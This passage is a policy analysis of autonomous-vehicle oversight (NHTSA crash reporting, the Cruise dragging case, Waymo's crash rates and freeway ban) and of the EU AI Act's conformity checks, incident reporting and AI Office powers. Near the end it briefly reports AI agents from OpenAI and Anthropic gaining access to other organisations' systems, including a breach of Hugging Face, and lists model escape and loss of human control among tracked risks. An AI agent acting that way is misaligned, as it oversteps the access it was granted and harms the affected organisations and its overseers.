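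These powers let the DMV respond in proportion to the problem. A regulator that could only grant or revoke a permit might hesitate to act on a problem that occurs on only one type of road.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required crash reports from driverless-car companies since 2021, under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises.

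A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a system that handed control back to the driver a second before a crash might never appear in the data. The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, changed the deadlines and the treatment of minor crashes:

| Crash involving an automated driving system | Before June 2025 | Now |
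|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment or tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Other crashes | Monthly, with no minimum damage | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |

Companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 system only if someone dies or is treated in hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vulnerable road user is struck. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, even if that notice is an unconfirmed customer complaint or news story. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

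NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give the reasons for the longer deadline. One-day reports required companies to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a serious crash. The longer deadline looks sensible, since a one-day report has little value if nobody acts on it for days. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports and empty monthly reports, and now estimates the total paperwork at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

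A bigger weakness is that the order covers only crashes. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and a child jumps out of the way, the company does not have to report it under the order, although a regulator would want to know about such a near miss. NHTSA can still investigate if it learns of the event another way.

California covers part of this gap. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a danger to others. This works only when an officer sees the violation. Companies must also send the DMV their California crash reports in full, on the federal deadlines, even if NHTSA withdraws the federal order. That order lasts three years from April 2025, but NHTSA has planned to make crash reporting permanent, according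 to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

### Cruise: what the company left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing the street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over to the kerb with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

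Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next day, but the company's public account emphasised that a human driver had caused the first collision and that its own car had braked. The video it showed journalists ended before the dragging began.

The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the crash video Cruise showed the agency on 3 October. The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned of the dragging later from another government agency. They received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown them the full video from the start. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus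 them" attitude towards regulators, but no evidence that staff had set out to deceive regulators in those meetings.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, because its first report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and its ten-day update both left out the dragging.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's passenger permit the same day, and two days later Cruise halted driverless service across the country. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that controlled whether they pulled over after a crash. Its chief executive resigned that month.

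The fines came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. NHTSA required the company to send regular reports on its fleet, including miles driven. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did much more damage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

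The case shows a problem with any reporting system in which the company involved writes the report. Most of what Cruise said was true, including that a human driver hit the woman first and that the robotaxi braked. But Cruise left out the fact that mattered most for safety, since the same software was running in hundreds of other cars. Regulators could correct the account only because they eventually obtained the full video and shared information with each other. Earlier contact with the company, one of NHTSA's reasons for relaxing its deadline, would not have solved the problem, because Cruise met regulators the day after the crash.

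California's current rules are stronger in some respects. The DMV can demand video and sensor data after a collision, and it can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. Some state laws on frontier models also penalise misleading reports. But the rule on data recorders requires cars to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and sets no minimum for the period afterwards. It should set one, because Cruise's car did its most avoidable harm after the collision.

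### Why crash counts need miles and a human baseline

Even complete and honest crash reports must be interpreted alongside data on use, which for cars mainly means miles driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that the federal order does not require companies to disclose their mileage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, ran into this problem when it analysed federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That left 736 crashes, and the researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of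 these, Cruise for 50 and Zoox, another robotaxi company, for 10.

Those numbers alone can't show whether Waymo is more dangerous than Zoox. Waymo's is nine times as high, but Waymo may have driven far more than nine times as many miles. Nobody outside Zoox could check, because Waymo was the only company in the study that published its driverless mileage. California's 2026 rules require every company with a deployment permit to report its miles each quarter, so the DMV, at least, should be able to calculate rates per mile.

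A fair comparison of crash rates must also account for the many crashes that human drivers don't report. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A driverless-car company faces legal penalties for leaving out a crash, and its cars have sensors that record most bumps. Comparing all of its reported crashes with police records of human crashes would therefore overstate the risk of its cars relative to human drivers.

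Location matters as well, as Waymo's figures through June 2026 show. They give the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles:

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
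| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

A car with three injury crashes per million miles would be much safer than the average human driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than the average one in Phoenix. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in about 182 injury crashes. At the human rate, they would have been in about 1,023, so they had about 841 fewer, which is the 82% reduction. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

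### How far to trust the 82%

Waymo produced this estimate about its own cars, but it used NHTSA's published crash reports and listed the ones it counted so that others can repeat the work. The most debatable step is raising the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be large, at about 74%.

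Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police data on human drivers exclude such crashes too, so the comparison is consistent, but it would miss a crash in which a robotaxi braked suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but this figure is based on small numbers, with about three such crashes where the human rate would predict about 58.

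IIHS reached a similar result for injuries with its own method. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report. Waymo had 76% fewer of these crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS relied on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash reports. A company could hide a scraped bumper fairly easily, but hundreds of injuries would be much harder to hide because injured people talk to police, hospitals and lawyers.

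Waymo's cars are very likely involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets. This conclusion doesn't extend to freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway bar

Waymo's recent recalls have mostly concerned specific situations that its cars handled badly. In May 2025, it recalled about 1,200 cars that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. Owners of recalled cars usually have to take them to a dealer, but Waymo owns its fleet and can send new software to every car. It had installed the fix before it announced this recall.

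The next recall, in December 2025, followed reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing. It said it had installed corrected software across the fleet by 17 November. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began investigating on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the fix.

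Road closures have caused similar trouble. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. California had already restricted the company's operations after incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem came back.

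On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways throughout California. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and, in a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were present, and noted that the entries had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes.

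The freeway restriction applies to both the deployment and the driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. It says it will continue freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

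Just over a week after the order, Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was because some cars had failed to obey police officers' hand signals to stay stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the entire fleet. The closed-lane recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem. The company had reportedly already updated the software for the hand-signal problem but was still developing a remedy for closed lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). At the end of November, its cars remained off freeways. The DMV will allow them back only when Waymo shows that it has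 fixed the problem.

This history is compatible with the 82% figure, because a driver can be much safer than average overall and still have one dangerous habit. Human drivers are bad at staying sober and awake, while Waymo's cars have trouble with unusual instructions, such as a row of cones or an officer's raised hand. That mistake has happened 11 times without hurting anyone, so it barely affects an injury rate averaged over 271 million miles, even though another could kill a road crew.

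Barring the cars from freeways was reasonable, because the fixes had failed, the possible harm was severe and the DMV could remove the hazard without taking the cars off city streets. The bar might still lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, since some passengers will now travel in more dangerous cars. Waymo's published comparison does not show whether its cars are safer there, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets.

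### When a software update needs permission

A software update can change the behaviour of thousands of cars almost at once. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which makes one car more dangerous, a faulty update affects the whole fleet. The law treats updates differently depending on their purpose, and many need neither a new permit nor a public notice.

In California, a software update needs a permit amendment only if it makes one of the seven listed changes. A company must therefore get approval before deploying software that lets a car use freeways for the first time or drive in rain that its permit excludes. But it could replace the model that predicts what pedestrians will do without an amendment, as long as it kept the same streets, speeds and hours.

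California approves the conditions in which a car drives and largely leaves the software to the company. It requires companies to promise updates that improve safety or keep up with changes in traffic law, but it does not ask to see the test results for each update. The FDA is stricter, since a significant change to a medical device needs either a new clearance or a plan accepted in advance.

An update counts as part of a recall when it fixes a safety-related defect. Under federal rules, a manufacturer that decides such a defect exists must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if it has already fixed every car. In California, it must also send the DMV a copy of the notice on the same day. The company usually decides first whether a problem is a safety defect or just something to improve, so two companies could release the same fix and only one might call it a recall. NHTSA can investigate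 and press for a recall.

California's rules may also discourage companies from announcing a defect early. The DMV can immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open recall of their driving software. Waymo's closed-lane recall covers its entire fleet and has no remedy yet, so the DMV could apparently have suspended every Waymo car in the state. A company that waited until its fix was ready would run less risk of suspension. The DMV should make clear that if a company reports a defect promptly, the department will normally restrict only the affected kind of driving, as it did with Waymo.

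If a software update neither changes the permitted operating conditions nor fixes a recognised defect, the company can generally release it without telling the public or applying to the DMV. Officials may learn which version a car was running only when they ask about an incident. The federal crash form also includes the version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, along with the written account of the crash and whether the car was operating within its approved conditions. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether crashes increased after an update.

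Crash rates would be slow to reveal a problem with a new software version. At Waymo's current rate, a new version would drive about 1.5 million miles for each injury crash and about 90 million for each crash with a serious injury or death. The company might replace the software several times before the worst crashes revealed a problem. Near misses are more common and would give an earlier warning, so regulators should require companies to report them, along with the software version and the miles driven on it.

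## The EU AI Act: conformity checks, model obligations and serious-incident reports

California must approve a driverless car before it carries the public. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many more kinds of AI but rarely requires companies to get a public authority's permission. Providers check most high-risk systems themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess the risks and report to the EU, but they don't need approval before releasing a model.

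The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. When an employer buys software to screen CVs, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

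Some AI systems are high-risk because they serve as safety components of products that need an outside check under EU law, such as lifts or medical devices. The same applies to AI software that is itself such a product, as diagnostic software often is.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to narrow this category. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would usually be excluded, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would count. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group that includes cars and aircraft, for which sector-specific laws set most of the rules.

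Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, list the eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, jobs, essential services (such as credit and public benefits), the courts, migration and law enforcement.

A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption could cover software that converts CVs into a standard layout, but it never covers profiling, such as ranking applicants by their personal characteristics. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

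### Who checks the system

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Few of them contain numbers. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must decide what level is appropriate for its product.

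In seven of the eight areas of use, the provider carries out the whole assessment, and nobody outside the company has to examine the results. The provider checks its own quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products), compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe.

Biometrics is the exception. A provider of facial recognition software may assess itself only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European technical standards the EU has officially recognised, or the "common specifications" the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

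For regulated products, the existing product law determines who checks the product. If medical device law requires a notified body to assess a diagnostic tool, for example, the manufacturer goes through one procedure that also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option, but the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

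After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which may be digital. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears with the mark. A CE mark without this number on hiring software therefore shows only that the provider itself has declared that the software complies.

Providers of systems in the eight areas must also register them before release. Most entries go into a public EU database. Entries for law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

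The Omnibus added a stricter gate for a small group of systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for testing a high-risk system before release if the system needs an outside assessment and the company built it on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. Notified bodies do the testing on the Commission's behalf. This should mainly affect biometric systems, since the other areas of use do not require an outside assessment.

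### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament backed delaying the rules by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

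| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight areas of use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin need no assessment until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider sold or put into service at least one unit of the same type and model before the rules began. If a company sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

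This exemption rewards companies that release early and then leave the design alone, even when an update would make the system safer. The Omnibus also does not explain whether, for systems that learn in use, regular retraining on new data is a significant change of design or part of normal operation. The Commission should settle this before December 2027, because many providers could otherwise argue that a system whose behaviour has changed a great deal still has its original design.

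### Which changes reopen the assessment

The provider must repeat the assessment if it makes a substantial modification to a system that has passed. The Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn, the Act adds an exception much like the American change control plan for medical devices. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes.

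Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and retrains it every month on employers' decisions about whom to interview. At the first assessment, the company documents the monthly retraining, the type of data, a minimum accuracy, and a limit on the difference between the shares of equally qualified men and women that the software recommends. Later changes might then have these results:

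| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that stays within the limits | No | The company planned and assessed it |
| Retraining that pushes the gap between men and women past the limit | Yes, if the company releases the new version | The result is outside the plan and affects compliance |
| Faster servers that leave the rankings unchanged | No | Compliance and purpose stay the same |
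| Scoring recorded interviews as well as CVs | Almost certainly | The new data brings risks that the first assessment did not cover |
| Ranking current staff for dismissal | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |

The second case could easily happen. If the software ranks women too low, employers interview fewer women, and the next month's training data seems to confirm the low rankings. The Act requires providers of learning systems to reduce these feedback loops as far as possible. A sensible company would test each retrained version before release and keep the old one if the new one failed.

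An employer that substantially modifies the software, for instance by retraining it to judge applicants differently, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The American device rules have a gap here, because a change control plan binds only the company that holds it. But the employer would have to recognise that its change was substantial.

The main weakness for hiring software is that the same company writes the plan, decides whether a change fits it, and carries out any new assessment. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it. A European provider could set generous limits, and perhaps nobody would examine them until an authority asked for the documents. Medical software gets more scrutiny because a notified body usually assesses it.

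### Monitoring and the definition of a serious incident

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. They write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan and required it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

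Article 73 of the Act then requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
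- serious harm to property or the environment

*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the European Commission would apply these terms. Its examples of incidents or malfunctions include a significant drop in accuracy, which could help catch the gradual failures that American device reports tend to miss. However, the provider has to report the drop only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so near misses do not have to be reported.

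The draft defines some of the harms narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, for example when hiring software excludes applicants because of their ethnicity or gender. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, as when a power substation would take years to replace. A blackout that engineers fixed within a day would probably not qualify, unless it caused another listed harm such as a death. These definitions exclude many events that a regulator could learn from.

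Critics also worry that companies may not know which incidents they must report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* argues that the law is vague about how serious an incident must be, and questions whether everyone will interpret it the same way. The draft's examples help, but two providers could still disagree about whether a biased credit model had interfered with rights on a large enough scale.

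### The causal link and the deadlines

The causal test is broad. Under the European Commission's draft, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The malfunction can also cause harm indirectly, through a person's decision, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment. This is sensible because most high-risk systems advise a person who makes the final decision.

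But the draft excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use and from users' unexpected errors. A provider might therefore argue that a doctor should have noticed the mistake. The final guidance should explain that relying on a plausible output is an expected use of the product. Otherwise this exclusion could remove many of the cases that "indirectly" covers.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach that harms people's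 collective interests across several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

These deadlines are short enough to be useful, but they begin only when someone notices an incident. Hiring software could discriminate for a year without triggering the 15-day limit if neither the provider nor the employers compared results across groups. The monitoring plan therefore matters more than the deadline for this kind of harm.

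After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft lists software updates and changes to log files as examples. This requirement protects evidence that a routine update might erase. The provider only has to inform the authorities, so it can make an urgent fix without waiting for their permission. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

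Medical device makers report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, and report deaths and injuries under device law. This avoids duplicate reports, but a regulator looking for patterns in AI failures would need to combine both sets of records.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had passed.

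The starting date for these reports is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set providers' main duties, but it did not postpone Article 73, which formally began to apply in August 2026. But Latvijas Banka says that incident reporting will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Its reading is more practical because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in effect.

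### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are partly exempt. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

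The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify this.

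A provider that has met its obligations can release the model without waiting for the Commission to examine it, because the notification does not start an approval process.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, although xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Signing does not prove compliance, because the Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has met the law.

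### Model reports and incident deadlines

A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a safety framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must consider four risks for every model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The developer then prepares a model report for each model, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer judges the risks acceptable. The report must also name conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The Code makes exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

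The AI Office must have the report by the time the developer releases the model, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might therefore not see the complete test results until three weeks after release, when millions of people may already be using the model.

The rules on changes are stronger. A developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation during use, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. If the developer makes a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing it. For its most capable models, it must generally send an updated report at least every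 six months.

This duty covers most of the changes that a training-compute threshold misses. However, it applies only if the developer judges a change to be material, so the AI Office may not know about changes the developer considers minor.

In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examined who inside a company should make such judgements. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective, and to give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. This could prevent the team that wants to launch a product from being the only one to assess it.

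The Code's incident deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, but include a category for security breaches:

| Harm | High-risk system, Article 73 | Systemic-risk model, Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
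| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Near misses do not need an incident report, although they may require a new model report.

OpenAI reported its agents' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the AI Office. Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the law required this report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that it did. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

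### When another company becomes the provider

Under the EU's rule for fine-tuning, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. Typical fine-tuning would use about 3 × 10²³.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission's guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

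This rule spares thousands of small companies from writing safety reports about minor adjustments. But it is based on the size of a change, regardless of its effect, so a company could remove a model's safeguards with very little computation without becoming its provider. The Commission's guidelines should add a second test for changes that weaken safeguards or are meant to create dangerous abilities.

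A company can become the provider of a high-risk system much more easily. If a recruitment agency starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants, and the chatbot's maker offered it for other purposes, the agency has changed the intended purpose to a high-risk one. That makes the agency the provider, even if it did no training, and it will have to carry out the conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

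An agency would struggle to do this without help from the chatbot's maker. The Omnibus requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and to give the new provider access for testing. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many companies will probably do so in their terms of use.

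### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

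The office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Stan reports that the office can do this before the model is released. However, a developer does not need a favourable evaluation to launch a model.

If the office finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the office can make them binding and close the matter.

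The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Inspections will be less useful against companies that keep most of their staff and records in the United States.

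So far, the AI Office is reported to have used these powers only to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, copyright and transparency.

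The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

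On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of the action reported by late November went that far. Starting with questions is reasonable, since the office needs evidence before it removes a product that many people use. But the threat will lose force if the answers are poor and the office does not act.

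### Cost and missing standards

Companies object that the high-risk rules are expensive. In 2021, the Commission's impact assessment estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. But a supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with ten employees may have to pay this, unlike a large medical device maker, which already has such a system.

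The Omnibus partly addresses this objection by allowing smaller companies to use simpler documentation and quality procedures. Most providers will also assess themselves, so they won't have to wait for an outside body. Cost is therefore a good reason to help small companies, but a weaker one for exempting hiring or credit software altogether, because a small company's product can affect thousands of people.

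The lack of standards is a more convincing reason for the delay. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company must decide what counts as adequate data or human oversight, and may learn years later that the authority disagrees. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the extra time.

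Supporters of an earlier start could reply that the Act never made standards a condition of compliance. Providers can use other methods, and the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards are late. Regulators also learn from early cases. On balance, a delay of 16 months for the eight areas of use was defensible, but a second delay would be much harder to justify. The Commission originally proposed to link the start to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. Fixed dates are better because companies that help write the standards gain nothing by working slowly.

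### Self-assessment and late enforcement

In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups also object that the Act's most demanding duties for general-purpose models depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training computation and test results.

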